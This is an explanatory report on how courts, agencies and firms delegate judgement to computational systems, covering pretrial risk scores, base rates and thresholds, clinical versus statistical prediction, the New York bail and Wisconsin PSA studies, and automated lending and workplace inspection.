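# How institutions delegate judgement to computers: gains, failures and governance

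## What institutions hand to computers, and how much

Courts, government agencies, companies and armed forces make judgements about particular cases, such as whether to release a defendant before trial, which benefit claims to investigate, what discount to offer a customer, or whether an object on a radar screen is a threat. Officials once made these judgements alone, with the help of files and rules, but many institutions now hand part of the work to a computational system. The term covers hand-written rules, statistical formulas, machine-learning models (which derive their own rules from past cases) and language models (which learn from large amounts of text to read documents and write answers). This is delegation, whether the system only advises or makes the decision itself.

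Institutions delegated judgement to computers before the current interest in artificial intelligence. The local court in Stuttgart introduced automated payment orders, a quick procedure for collecting debts, on 1 October 1982. It has since dealt with about 30 million cases automatically, according to *Modernisierung Online-Mahnverfahren* (2024), a report by the regional statistics office, Statistisches Landesamt Baden-Württemberg. The technology is not always advanced. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of risk prediction in criminal courts, found that most of the tools in use rest on older statistical methods. It found only one advanced machine-learning system in use, at Pennsylvania's parole board.

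Nobody has a full count of such systems. The US federal government comes closest with a yearly inventory of its AI uses, which listed 3,611 across 56 agencies in 2025, up from 1,757 the year before. About half of them, 1,818, were in operation or on trial, according to Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026). *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026), from the think tank Brookings, counts 41 agencies. It puts growth at 69% rather than 105% because it starts from a higher total for 2024. Both counts leave a good deal out, because the Office of Management and Budget's instructions for the inventory, *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025), exempt the Defense Department and don't require agencies to list off-the-shelf commercial products one by one.

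### What the system produces

A score is a number attached to a case, usually to estimate how likely an outcome is. Some US courts use a score called the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) when deciding whether to release a defendant before trial. APPR, the organisation that helps courts use the tool, describes the method in *How the PSA Works*. The PSA assigns points for nine facts about the defendant, including age, pending charges, past convictions and missed hearings. The points convert into two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk of missing a hearing and one for the risk of a new arrest, plus a flag for the risk of a violent offence.

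A rule-based determination applies fixed conditions and gives a result instead of an estimate. For a German payment order, for example, a creditor fills in a form, and the court's computer checks that the application meets the formal requirements and issues the order. The court does not examine whether the debtor owes the money, as the European e-Justice Portal's *European payment order* explains.

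Staff given a ranked list start at the top and work down for as long as time allows. FBI field offices use machine learning to triage threats, according to Brookings. Staff may never read a report that lands near the bottom of such a ranking, even though the ranking itself doesn't decide anything about individual reports.

Drafted text, such as a summary of a file, a letter or a proposed decision, is the newest of the four outputs. It leaves less for the reader to do than a score does. A judge who sees a score of 4 out of 6 still has to work out what follows from it. Park (2026) points out in *Behavioural feasible set* that a language model's recommendation is already a proposed action with reasons attached.

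### How far the delegation goes

The same computer output can carry very different weight. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026) attributes the authority of computer systems to how their outputs enter an organisation's decision procedures.

When a system's output is advice, as with the PSA, a person makes the decision. Each locality draws up a table that matches PSA scores to conditions of release, but the judge also weighs other information, and California Courts' *The Public Safety Assessment (PSA)* states that the judge always makes the final decision.

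Suppose a company lets an AI agent pre-approve requests for discounts, which *The Authority Resolution Framework* (2026) describes as increasingly common among makers of consumer goods. If a sales manager can reverse an approval but does not have to confirm it, the agent's decision is the default, and it stands if the manager is too busy to act.

An automatic decision with appeal takes effect without anyone looking at it first, and is reviewed only if the person affected objects. The debtor who receives a German payment order has two weeks to oppose it and doesn't have to give reasons. If the debtor stays silent, the creditor can apply for an enforcement order, which has the force of a default judgment. Stuttgart has issued more than 20 million enforcement orders since 1982. Nobody can tell from that total how many of the debtors really owed the money, because silence has the same legal effect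 as agreement.

Computers act automatically, with no time for review, mostly in military settings. The US Defense Department defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". The definition includes weapons that an operator supervises and can override, as DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) notes. But the operator may have only seconds to override a weapon responding to an incoming missile, and no appeal can undo a strike. The definition may change, because a presidential memorandum of June 2026 ordered an update of the directive that contains it within 90 days and a review every year thereafter, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. Firms are also giving computers more autonomy, though with lower stakes. *Agentic AI Autonomy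 Assessment* (2026) describes supply-chain systems that once only made recommendations and can now start and carry out tasks.

Whether a system advises or decides has legal consequences. Under the Biden administration, US agencies had to give extra information about systems that could "control or significantly influence" outcomes affecting people's rights or safety. The Trump administration narrowed the test to systems that serve as "the principal basis" for an outcome. Brookings found 32 uses that agencies had moved out of the stricter category between 2024 and 2025. For more than half of them, the agencies' reason was that the system was not the principal basis for a decision. The 32 uses include the FBI's threat triage. An agent still decides which threats to pursue, so the ranking is formally only advice, but it effectively makes the decision if the agent reads only the top of the list.

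### The right to decide and control over the decision

Economists have terms for this gap. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, call the right to decide formal authority and effective control over decisions real authority. Their model of human hierarchies explains how a superior can lose real authority while keeping formal authority.

A superior and a subordinate must choose one project from several that look alike until somebody studies them. Study takes effort. The superior learns what the projects are worth with probability *E*, and the subordinate with probability *e*. A superior who knows the facts picks the best project for the institution, whatever the subordinate recommends. A superior who does not know them accepts the recommendation, because a blind choice could turn out much worse. Let *B* be the value of the superior's best project, and *α*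 the fraction of that value which the subordinate's favourite yields on average. Before the cost of effort, the superior can then expect

*E* × *B* + (1 − *E*) × *e* × *α* × *B*.

The first term covers the cases in which the superior really decides. The second covers those in which the superior signs what somebody else has chosen, which happens with probability (1 − *E*) × *e*. If a head of department has time to study one file in ten, and the subordinate masters nine in ten, the subordinate controls 81 decisions in 100 without holding any formal authority. Approving without study is the superior's best choice as long as the two sides' interests overlap at all, and nobody in the model is lazy or deceived.

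Aghion and Tirole also list conditions that shift control to subordinates, including overload, urgent decisions, and a rule that several superiors must agree before any of them can intervene. Offices with heavy caseloads face at least the first two, and have the most reason to buy a computational system. Park extends the argument to machines, saying that a system that proposes the options and frames the trade-offs between them can gain real authority even though managers still give final approval.

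Officials sometimes keep control, however. They often have private information, meaning facts that they see and the system does not. A judge may notice remorse, or a gang tattoo, that no database records. The judge may also be swayed by tiredness or a defendant's manner, which predict little. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that judges often override risk scores and that the scores have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. The model predicts that real authority will stay with an official who has useful information and the time to act on it.

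The comparison with a human subordinate is limited because subordinates in the original model put in more effort when they gain authority. Software has no such motive, but the people around it do. *From Automation to Augmentation* (2026) discusses a model in which a firm may refuse to delegate to an AI that performs better than its staff, because workers who no longer decide have less reason to develop their judgement. This result is theoretical, and the literature the paper surveyed contained only nine direct pieces of evidence on decision authority.

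Buying a system also brings in an outside supplier. The supplier of a language model trains it towards certain values before selling it, and the buyer can change the model's instructions but not that training. Park compared versions of Meta's Llama model from before and after such training and found the later version much less able to change its recommendation when the circumstances gave good reason to. The test used invented business scenarios, so it measured the model's flexibility rather than what happened in any firm. Still, it suggests that some authority can pass to a supplier that never sees the cases being decided.

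An institution's official records of who makes decisions may be wrong even before it delegates any to a computer. *The Authority Resolution Framework* describes a hypothetical company where discounts depend in practice on someone who has no formal authority in its software. An AI agent set up from the official list of roles would follow written policy but have no way to recognise the person everyone relies on.

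### Scores, thresholds and errors

A score leads to action only after the institution sets a threshold, the level above which it treats a case differently.

An agency receives 10,000 claims, of which 1% are fraudulent. That 1% is the base rate, which is how common the outcome is before anyone computes a score. At the agency's chosen threshold, the system catches 90% of the fraudulent claims and wrongly flags 5% of the honest ones.

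| | Fraudulent | Honest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 495 | 585 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 9,405 | 9,415 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

The 495 honest claims that the system flags are false positives, and the 10 frauds that it misses are false negatives. Of the 585 people under suspicion, 90 committed fraud, or about 15%. This surprises many people, who expect a system that catches 90% of frauds to be right about 90% of the time when it raises a flag. The reason is that honest claimants outnumber fraudulent ones by 99 to 1, so a small error rate among them produces more flags than a high success rate among the frauds. In general, if *b* is the base rate, *s* the share of frauds caught and *f* the share of honest claims wrongly flagged, the proportion of flags that are correct is

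*s* × *b* ÷ (*s* × *b* + *f* × (1 − *b*)).

With the agency's figures, that is 0.009 ÷ 0.0585, or 0.154. If 10% of claims were fraudulent, the same system would flag 900 frauds and 450 honest claims, so two in three flags would be correct. A buyer who sees only the second result may badly misjudge how well the system will work on their own claims.

The flag is still useful because it raises the chance of fraud from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 7. That is reason enough to ask a claimant for receipts, but a poor reason to stop their payments without asking. How good a system must be therefore depends on how much judgement the institution delegates to it.

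Overall accuracy hides all this. The system is right on 9,495 of the 10,000 claims, or about 95%. A system that never flagged anybody would be right on 99% but catch no fraud. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi give the same warning about predicting reoffending where few people reoffend.

Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. Suppose a stricter setting wrongly flags 99 honest claims instead of 495, but catches only 60 frauds instead of 90. Statistics can describe this trade-off, but whether it is worthwhile depends on how the agency weighs false accusations against lost money. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi therefore treat the choice of threshold as a normative question. In many systems, a technician or supplier makes that choice when setting up the software.

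### Why institutions delegate

The most obvious reasons to automate are volume and cost. Courts in North Rhine-Westphalia, Germany's most populous state, took in 1,802,138 payment-order cases in 2025, according to JM NRW's *Geschäftsentwicklung der Mahnsachen vor den Amtsgerichten* (2026), the justice ministry's caseload table. A clerk needs about seven minutes to type in one paper form, by the estimate that Statistisches Landesamt Baden-Württemberg uses. At that rate, data entry alone would take some 210,000 hours a year. Automation is also faster: German courts usually process an application on the day it arrives, as FIM Portal's *Applying for an order for payment* notes. It is more consistent too, since a formula gives identical files the same result, and APPR's *PSA Requirements* (2022) forbids court staff to calculate PSA scores by hand, in order to avoid human error. There is also evidence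 that formulas often predict better than experts. Protection from blame is harder to document, since institutions seldom list it among their aims, but the incentive is clear. An official who follows a score and is wrong can point to the score, while one who departed from it must defend a personal judgement. Even an official who doubts the score therefore has a reason to follow it. This incentive is separate from automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without using available contrary evidence.

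### From aim to correction

A delegated judgement passes through seven stages, and an error can enter at any of them. For the PSA, the stages are as follows.

1. Aim: the court wants defendants to come to their hearings and to commit no crimes while they wait for trial.
2. Target: the tool predicts recorded events that stand in for that aim, namely a missed hearing to which the court responds with a warrant or similar step, and a new arrest. An arrest is not proof of a crime, and many crimes lead to no arrest.
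3. Data: nine facts about age, charges and criminal history go into the calculation, and whatever else the judge may know stays out.
4. Output: the court receives two scores and a flag for violence.
5. Human use: the judge reads them beside the local table of release conditions and the rest of the file, and follows them or does not.
6. Action: the defendant goes home, goes home under conditions, or stays in jail.
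7. Correction: the defendant can challenge the decision, and the court can compare past scores with what people later did. The comparison works only for those whom a judge released, because a person in jail has no chance to miss a hearing.

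## Why a formula can predict better than an expert

Research on whether formulas predict better than experts began in psychology. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl published *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, a book about two ways of turning facts about a person into a forecast. In the clinical method, an expert considers the facts, sometimes with colleagues, and reaches a judgement. In the statistical or mechanical method, somebody puts the facts into an equation or another fixed rule. Grove and Meehl's *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* defines both as ways of combining a given set of data, so the comparison leaves open who should gather the facts. A formula can, for example, use a psychiatrist's rating of a patient's mood from an interview.

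Meehl reviewed the studies available at the time and concluded that they strongly favoured the statistical method, according to *Clinical versus statistical prediction* (2005), an assessment of Meehl's work. Grove, Zald and colleagues later made a much larger comparison, pooling 136 studies of health and human behaviour in *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (2000). Formulas were about 10% more accurate than experts on average. Formulas did substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis, and experts did substantially better in 6% to 16%. In the rest, the two were about equally accurate. More experienced experts fared no better against the formulas, and experts did relatively worse when they had interview material.

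*The Meta-Analysis of Clinical Judgment Project* (2006), a later meta-analysis limited to mental health practitioners, covered 67 studies from 56 years of research. It found statistical methods somewhat more accurate than practitioners, by about 13% in the most rigorous group of studies. These margins are modest, but even equal accuracy can be a reason to use the formula, since applying it to another case costs almost nothing and an expert's time stays expensive.

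Meehl accepted one exception, now known as the broken leg. An equation might give a high probability that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, but anyone who learns that the professor broke a leg this morning should ignore it. The equation has no variable for broken legs because they are too rare to show up in past data. The exception is narrow, since the new fact has to be well established and nearly decisive. A clinician's feeling that a patient seems unusually motivated is neither, and an expert who treats every such feeling as a broken leg will lose most of the formula's advantage.

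### Noise and private information

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi write a machine's prediction as *f*(*X*), where *X* stands for the recorded facts and *f* for the way the machine combines them. They write a judge's prediction as *g*(*X*, *U*, *ε*). *U* is private information, which gives the judge more to go on than the machine has. *ε* is noise, meaning anything that affects the judgement without bearing on the outcome, such as tiredness, and it can make the judge's prediction worse.

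The judge's way of combining facts, *g*, may also be cruder than it looks. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a bail experiment in which a rule using only two factors best described how 75.5% of the participants decided. They also cite studies of asylum cases in which judges differed enormously, although courts had assigned the cases at random.

Noise alone can make an expert predict less accurately than a formula that uses the expert's own method. Suppose a formula's scores correlate at 0.60 with the outcome, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. An expert uses the same weights as the formula but applies them inconsistently. When the expert judges the same files again months later, having forgotten them, the two sets of judgements correlate at only 0.5.

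Each judgement is then the formula's score plus a random error. Let the scores have a variance of 1 and the errors a variance of *n*. Two judgements of one file share the score but not the error, so they correlate at 1 ÷ (1 + *n*). For that to equal 0.5, *n* must be 1, which means that half the variation in the expert's judgements is noise. The judgements therefore correlate with the formula's scores at √0.5, or about 0.71, and with the outcome at

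0.60 × √0.5 ≈ 0.42.

The share of the variation in outcomes that the prediction explains, which is the square of the correlation, falls from 36% to 18%, even though the expert knows the right weights. Averaging several judgements would recover part of the loss, because random errors tend to cancel. With four independent judgements of each file, the correlation rises to 0.60 ÷ √1.25, or about 0.54, which is still below the 0.60 that the formula achieves with a single calculation.

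Private information can reverse the result. Suppose the expert also knows something that is unrelated to the recorded facts and correlates with the outcome at *v*, and that the expert gives it the ideal weight. If the expert's repeated judgements of the same case correlate at *r*, the expert's accuracy is

√*r* × √(0.60² + *v*²).

This exceeds the formula's 0.60 when *v*² is greater than 0.36 × (1 ÷ *r* − 1).

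| Correlation between the expert's repeated judgements | Correlation that private information needs with the outcome before the expert does better |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | above 0.60 |
| 0.8 | above 0.30 |
| 0.9 | above 0.20 |

The inconsistent expert in the first row needs private information that predicts as well as everything in the file combined, while a very consistent expert needs far less. Real experts probably need more than the table shows, because few give new information its ideal weight. Broken legs are so rare that they hardly raise *v*, though an expert who spots one is right to act on it.

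Some private information is private only because the database is poor. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) examined similar-looking bail cases in Harris County, Texas, that ended differently, and found three explanations in the judges' written reasons. Some records contained errors. Some defendants had a history in other counties, which the local data left out; one judge, for example, knew that a defendant had been in custody elsewhere. In the remaining cases the judge knew details of the event, such as how badly a man had beaten his wife, while the data held only the charge. Better record-keeping could give a formula the first two kinds of fact, but details of the event are harder to record in a table.

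### A test on New York's bail judges

*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) is the best-known modern comparison of judges with a formula. It studies bail because the decision depends on a prediction. People often dispute what a system should predict, but here the law had largely settled the question, since New York required judges to consider only whether a defendant would fail to return to court. In sentencing, a judge must also consider deterrence, retribution and remorse, so a formula that predicted reoffending better than the judge would not necessarily produce better sentences.

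The data covered arrests in New York City between November 2008 and November 2013. Of about 1.46 million cases, 758,027 involved a decision on pretrial release. According to their fuller 2017 working paper, Kleinberg and colleagues set 203,338 of these aside for a final check and worked with the other 554,689. Judges released 73.6% of the defendants, and 15.2% of those released missed a court date. The study's New York results, including its headline figure, use "crime" as shorthand for a missed court date.

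The researchers trained a machine-learning model on four-fifths of the working data and tested it on the remaining 110,938 cases. The model consists of many small decision trees, each a short series of yes-or-no questions about the defendant. The computer builds the trees one at a time, fitting each new tree mainly to the cases that the earlier ones predicted worst. The inputs were the defendant's current charge, criminal record and age, but not race. The model estimates each defendant's probability of missing court.

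#### Outcomes that nobody can see

As with the PSA, outcomes exist only for defendants whom a judge released. This is called the selective labels problem because judges' decisions determine which outcomes ("labels" in machine learning) appear in the data.

If released, jailed defendants might have behaved differently from released defendants with similar files, because judges see things that the files omit. Suppose judges notice gang tattoos, which the files do not mention, and jail every young defendant who has one. The outcome data then include only young defendants without tattoos, so young people as a group look safer than they are. A rule that released all young defendants would therefore do badly in practice despite doing well in a simulation. *Algorithmic Decision Making in the Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* (2018) warns that estimates may be badly biased when they ignore such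 unrecorded information. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that much of the older research on experts and formulas also ignored this problem, for instance by studying only the job applicants whom a firm had hired.

The problem arises only when the formula would release somebody whom the judge jailed, because researchers then have to guess what that person would have done. If the formula would jail somebody whom the judge released, they know what that person went on to do. Kleinberg and colleagues therefore began with findings that required no guessing.

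For the 1% of defendants with the highest predicted risk, the model predicted an average 62.6% chance of missing court, yet judges released 48.5% of them. Of those released, 56.3% missed court, nearly four times the average for all released defendants. This suggests that the judges were not picking out the safe ones by signs that the model lacked.

#### Lenient and strict judges

The judges might still have known the risk and accepted it, because they thought jailing somebody before trial was a serious harm. To test this, Kleinberg and colleagues compared lenient judges with strict ones. In New York, cases go largely to whichever judge is on duty, so within the same courthouse, month and day of the week, different judges see similar defendants. The most lenient fifth of judges released 82.9% of defendants, and the next fifth's release rate was 6.6 percentage points lower.

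If judges ranked defendants correctly and differed only in how risky a defendant had to be before they ordered jail, the stricter group would have jailed the same people as the lenient group, plus the riskiest of the rest. All of the extra detentions could have come from the riskiest 12% of defendants, but only about a third did. The others came from much lower on the risk scale. The judges were therefore misjudging who was risky, regardless of how willing they were to jail people.

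Those errors reduced the benefit of jailing more people. The second group of judges had a detention rate 6.6 percentage points higher than the most lenient group's, and cut missed court dates by 9.9%. The model could have achieved the same cut by raising the detention rate by 2.8 points, choosing whom to jail from the defendants the lenient judges released. If it had used the full 6.6 points, the cut would have been 20.1%. This calculation doesn't require guessing how jailed defendants would have behaved, because the lenient judges had released everyone it covers.

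The method assumes that lenient judges are no better than strict ones at reading signs that are not recorded in the file. If they were better, the people they released would be safer than their files suggested. The researchers checked this by training a model only on people released by lenient judges and using it to predict how people released by strict judges would behave. The predictions were accurate on average, which is evidence against lenient judges being better at reading those signs.

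#### The simulated gains

The headline figures come from a larger exercise, in which the model ranks all defendants by risk and a rule jails the riskiest first. At the judges' existing release rate, this rule would reduce missed court dates by 24.7%. Or it could keep missed court dates at their existing level and reduce jailing by 41.9%, from about 26% of defendants to about 15%.

These gains are simulated. No judge used the model, and the researchers assumed that judges would always follow it. Judges often depart from recommendations, and trials in which they receive scores are the proper test of how that affects the results. The researchers also had to guess the outcomes for jailed defendants whom the rule would release, and they used the outcomes of released defendants with similar files.

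Kleinberg and colleagues tested how much the results depended on that guess. In the most pessimistic version, they assumed that everyone the most lenient judges jailed would have missed court. The simulated reduction in missed court dates then shrank to about 14%, which is 58.3% of the original figure. The reduction in jailing shrank to about 19%, or 44.2% of the original. Much of the benefit remains because it comes mainly from jailing high-risk people whom judges had released, and those people's behaviour is on record.

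Another worry was that the rule might improve attendance at the expense of other things judges value. At the same release rate, however, the rule would also have reduced arrests for new offences by 11.1%. Black and Hispanic defendants made up 88.9% of those jailed under the judges and 90.1% under the rule. The rule kept almost all of its advantage when it was not allowed to jail more defendants from either group than the judges had.

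The machine-learning model's gain was 25% larger than that of logistic regression, an older, standard statistical formula, so most of the benefit did not require advanced technology. The gains were also not limited to New York. In a simulation using records of 151,461 people charged with felonies in 40 large US counties, crime fell by 18.8% at the same release rate, or jailing fell by 24.5% at the same crime rate. Crime here included missed court dates as well as new arrests.

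#### A model of the judges

Kleinberg and colleagues also built a model to predict whether a judge would jail a defendant with a given file. The model used no information about what defendants did after release, so it could learn only the judges' own habits. If the judges' departures from those habits reflected useful private information, the real judges should have done better than the model.

Judges did worse than a model built to imitate their own decisions. Researchers started with the defendants whom the most lenient judges had released, then simulated jailing more of them in the order given by the imitation. Raising the detention rate by 6.6 percentage points in this way cut missed court dates by 13.4%. The same increase cut them by 9.9% under the real judges and by 20.1% with a model of defendants' behaviour. Part of the imitation's advantage might have come from averaging many judges'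 views, so the researchers also built separate imitations from the caseloads of single judges. These outperformed the real judges as well.

This result shows the same effect as the worked example above, but in a real court. The imitation copied the judges' weights and left out whatever else had influenced them on the day. The judges may have had useful private information, but the noise that came with it did more harm than the information did good. The imitation still did not match the model of defendants' behaviour, which shows that the judges' weights were imperfect too. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note that the judges gave too much weight to the current charge, so they tended to release high-risk people who faced a minor charge and to treat low-risk people as dangerous when the charge was serious.

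### Which judges make mistakes, and where

A judge who jails a low-risk defendant and releases a high-risk one may have made a mistake, may know something that the file omits, or may care about something besides attendance. Rambachan (2024), in *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, reanalysed the New York cases to separate these explanations with weaker assumptions than Kleinberg and colleagues had used. The earlier study pooled the judges' decisions, which in Rambachan's reading assumes that they all had the same values and equally good private information. Rambachan examined each judge separately and allowed both to differ from judge to judge.

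Some set of values or some private information could justify any pattern of decisions, so Rambachan needed assumptions to identify mistakes. He assumed that certain facts, such as a record of missed hearings, matter to a judge only as signs of risk, while others, such as race, might affect the decision directly. Releases by more lenient judges put an upper limit on how risky the jailed defendants could have been. Suppose a judge released one group of defendants and jailed another group of the same race, and the released group missed court more often than the upper limit for the jailed group. Neither private information nor values consistent with the assumptions could explain that ranking.

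At least 20% of the judges failed this test. The figure is a minimum because a judge who passes may still make mistakes that cannot be detected in the data. The judges treated defendants with very high predicted risk too much like those with very low predicted risk, and their errors were concentrated in these two groups.

Rambachan then simulated two ways of using a formula and judged them by a weighted average of missed court dates and detention, making the least favourable assumption about unobserved outcomes. The first policy replaced the decisions of judges who made demonstrable mistakes, but only for the very high-risk and very low-risk defendants, where those mistakes occurred. It never did worse than the existing system and did up to 20% better. The second policy replaced the judges' decisions entirely, and could do up to 25% worse than the existing system, depending on how much weight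 detention received relative to missed court dates. The reanalysis supports the finding that many judges misjudge risk, but gives much less support to replacing them in every case.

### A score in use in Wisconsin

Both New York studies tested formulas that researchers had built for the studies. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) tested one that courts use, the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), in Dane County, Wisconsin. Judges there choose between cash bail and a signature bond, which lets the defendant go without paying. The county converts the PSA's scores into a recommendation for one or the other. The researchers gave the judge the recommendation in randomly selected cases, mainly to find out whether it improved the judge's decisions. The data can also be used to compare the judge alone with the recommendation alone.

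The judge decided 943 cases without seeing the recommendation. Ben-Michael and colleagues give the full breakdown in a longer version of the paper from 2024.

| | PSA recommended signature bond | PSA recommended cash bail |
|---|---|---|
| Judge chose signature bond | 510 | 195 |
| Judge chose cash bail | 89 | 149 |

The judge imposed cash bail in 238 cases, or 25%. The PSA recommended it in 344, or 36%.

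Selective labels are a problem here too, but only in the 89 cases where the judge wanted cash bail and the PSA did not recommend it. Where the judge and the PSA agreed, they were right or wrong together, so those cases cannot favour either. In the 195 cases where only the PSA recommended cash bail, the judge did not impose it, so the researchers could see what happened next. For the other 89, they calculated a range of possible results, using assumptions from the most to the least favourable to the PSA. Random assignment helped to narrow the range, because the judge sometimes made a different choice in similar cases in the other half of the experiment.

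Across the whole range, the PSA on its own produced substantially more false positives than the judge, meaning cash bail for people who would have stayed out of trouble without it. The two did not differ clearly on false negatives. Whether the judge did better overall depends on how bad each kind of error is. For new crimes of any kind, the judge did better if one unnecessary cash bail counted as at least 1.78 times as bad as one release that ended in a new crime. For violent crime, the threshold was only 0.35. Below these thresholds the data did not show which was better, and they did not favour the PSA at any weighting.

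Ben-Michael and colleagues gave the same facts to Llama 3, a language model that Meta released in 2024, and asked it to choose between release and cash bail. It was also harsher than the judge and made more errors. Llama 3 is far behind current models, so this result does not show how they would perform.

The Dane County evidence is limited to one county and 1,891 cases, about 40% of those enrolled in the experiment. The researchers describe their results as an illustration of the method rather than the final analysis.

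### Why the formula won in one place and lost in the other

The New York and Wisconsin findings are compatible because the studies tested different things. In New York, the researchers set the formula to release the same share of defendants as the judges did, so the comparison tested which of the two ranked defendants better. In Wisconsin, the researchers tested the formula's recommendations as the county had set them up, with a threshold that led it to recommend cash bail far more often than the judge imposed it. A formula can rank people better than a judge and still make more mistakes if its threshold is badly placed.

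Suppose that 250 of 1,000 defendants would commit a new offence if released without cash bail, and that a formula ranks defendants somewhat better than the judge. The figures below are invented, but the rates of cash bail are close to those in Dane County.

| | Cash bail imposed | Correctly imposed | False positives | False negatives | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | 250 | 80 | 170 | 170 | 340 |
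| Formula at the judge's rate | 250 | 100 | 150 | 150 | 300 |
| Formula at a stricter threshold | 365 | 130 | 235 | 120 | 355 |

At the judge's rate, the formula makes 40 fewer errors than the judge. At the stricter threshold, its ranking is unchanged, but it makes 15 more errors than the judge, and far more of them are false positives. The Wisconsin study does not show how the PSA would have done with a threshold matched to the judge's rate.

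The formulas also differed. The New York model was trained on more than 440,000 local cases and could use combinations of facts, such as a charge that signals risk only at certain ages. Courts in many places use the PSA with the same fixed points. This may explain part of the gap, though ordinary logistic regression also did well in New York, which suggests that a simple formula fitted to local data can do well.

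Whether a formula improves on judges depends on how well the judges predict, as well as on the formula's accuracy. Researchers often measure that accuracy by the chance that a person who will miss court gets a higher score than a person who will not, where 0.5 is no better than a coin toss. The New York model scored about 0.71. A review that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite puts six pretrial tools, including the PSA, between 0.64 and 0.73. Kleinberg and colleagues observe that even a weak formula would improve on judges who released people at random, while no formula could improve on judges who ranked everybody perfectly. The Wisconsin judge may have predicted better than the average judge in New York, with better private information or less noise. Neither study had judges decide the same case twice, which would have measured the noise directly.

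## Large gains in lending, inspection, cancer screening and weather forecasting

The New York bail study only simulated its gains, and the Wisconsin experiment covered one county. Lenders, cancer-screening programmes and weather services offer better evidence because they have used computational systems on a large scale and recorded the results. In workplace inspection, by contrast, researchers measured the gain from the inspections themselves but only simulated the gain from using a formula to choose sites.

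### Lending: credit scores and automated underwriting

Underwriting means deciding which loan applications to accept. In 1995 Freddie Mac, which buys home loans from US lenders, launched Loan Prospector, the first statistical system for underwriting mortgages. Its rival Fannie Mae soon followed with Desktop Underwriter. By 2002 lenders used one of these systems or their own for about two-thirds of US home mortgages, according to Credit Slips' *Automated Underwriting* (2006).

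Human underwriters often used "knock-outs", where one serious blemish on the file could end the application. A statistical system weighs all the facts together, so a large down payment can make up for an old missed bill. In the 2002 version of *Automated Underwriting and Lending Outcomes* (2001), Zorn, Gates and Perry found that the software predicted default more accurately than human underwriters, and that approvals rose as a result, especially for underserved applicants, such as people on low incomes. Freddie Mac staff wrote both this paper and the follow-up, Gates, Waldron and Zorn's *Automated Underwriting* (2003), so much of this evidence comes from the company that made the software.

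The best evidence on profits comes from car loans. In *The impact of credit scoring on consumer lending*, Einav, Jenkins and Levin (2013) studied a large car-finance company that adopted automated credit scoring. Profits appear to have risen by roughly $1,000 per loan. About half of the gain came from screening out high-risk borrowers, and the rest from offering larger or otherwise more generous loans to low-risk ones.

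An invented example illustrates the two effects. A lender has 100 applicants. Half have a 20% chance of default and half a 50% chance, but without a score the lender cannot tell the two groups apart. A repaid loan earns $3,000 and a default costs $4,000.

| Policy | Loans made | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|
| The same loan for everyone | 100 | $55,000 |
| Loans to the low-risk half only | 50 | $80,000 |
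| Loans to the low-risk half only, each a quarter larger | 50 | $100,000 |

The last row is based on the assumption that a larger loan is no more likely to fail. Of the 50 people the lender now refuses, 25 would have repaid. They lose out because of the remaining errors, and because of the selective labels problem the lender never finds out who they were. It could learn more by lending to a small random sample of those it would normally refuse, though this would lead to some extra defaults.

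Credit scoring also moved authority within the car-finance company. The published study found that dealerships' profits became more alike, which would make sense if the score replaced local knowledge that had been good at some dealerships and poor at others. This finding is less certain than the overall gain, because Einav and colleagues had concluded in a 2011 draft that all dealerships became more profitable but their profits hardly converged.

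Lenders take longer to learn whether they judged a mortgage well than a car loan, and data from good years doesn't show an automated system how loans perform in a crash. After the foreclosure crisis, US lenders tightened their standards sharply. *Underwriting Standards, Loan Products and Performance* found that this made another crisis less likely but greatly reduced credit for people with small down payments or poor credit histories. It also found that automated underwriting could help lenders reach these borrowers responsibly, now that the data included loans from a period of severe stress.

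### Inspection: a measured gain and a simulated one

The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) oversees about 8 million workplaces. According to Conversable Economist's *Improving Regulatory Targeting* (2024), OSHA can visit fewer than 1% of them even with help from state agencies, so its choice of sites matters a great deal.

One OSHA programme aimed inspections at dangerous workplaces and chose some of the sites at random. *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023) used the random choices to measure the effect of inspections. Each inspection led to 2.4 fewer serious injuries on average over the next five years, a 9% fall from an implied baseline of about 27 per workplace.

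That gain came from the inspectors' visits. Johnson and colleagues then used machine learning to estimate the effect of choosing different sites. They found that OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by inspecting the workplaces where a visit would prevent the most. OSHA had not used this rule, and in an essay for The Regulatory Review, *Making Workplaces Safer Through Machine Learning*, the researchers were still urging it to adopt machine learning.

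An inspection can sometimes prevent more injuries at a less dangerous workplace. Suppose one factory can expect 40 serious injuries and an inspection would prevent 5% of them, while another can expect 25 and an inspection would prevent 16%. A visit would prevent two injuries at the first factory and four at the second. To identify the second factory as the better choice, a formula must predict the effect of a visit, which cannot be estimated from injury data alone. Random inspections make this possible because they provide similar workplaces with and without a visit. In this case, however, targeting the workplaces with the most expected injuries would have prevented nearly as many injuries as targeting those with the largest expected effect.

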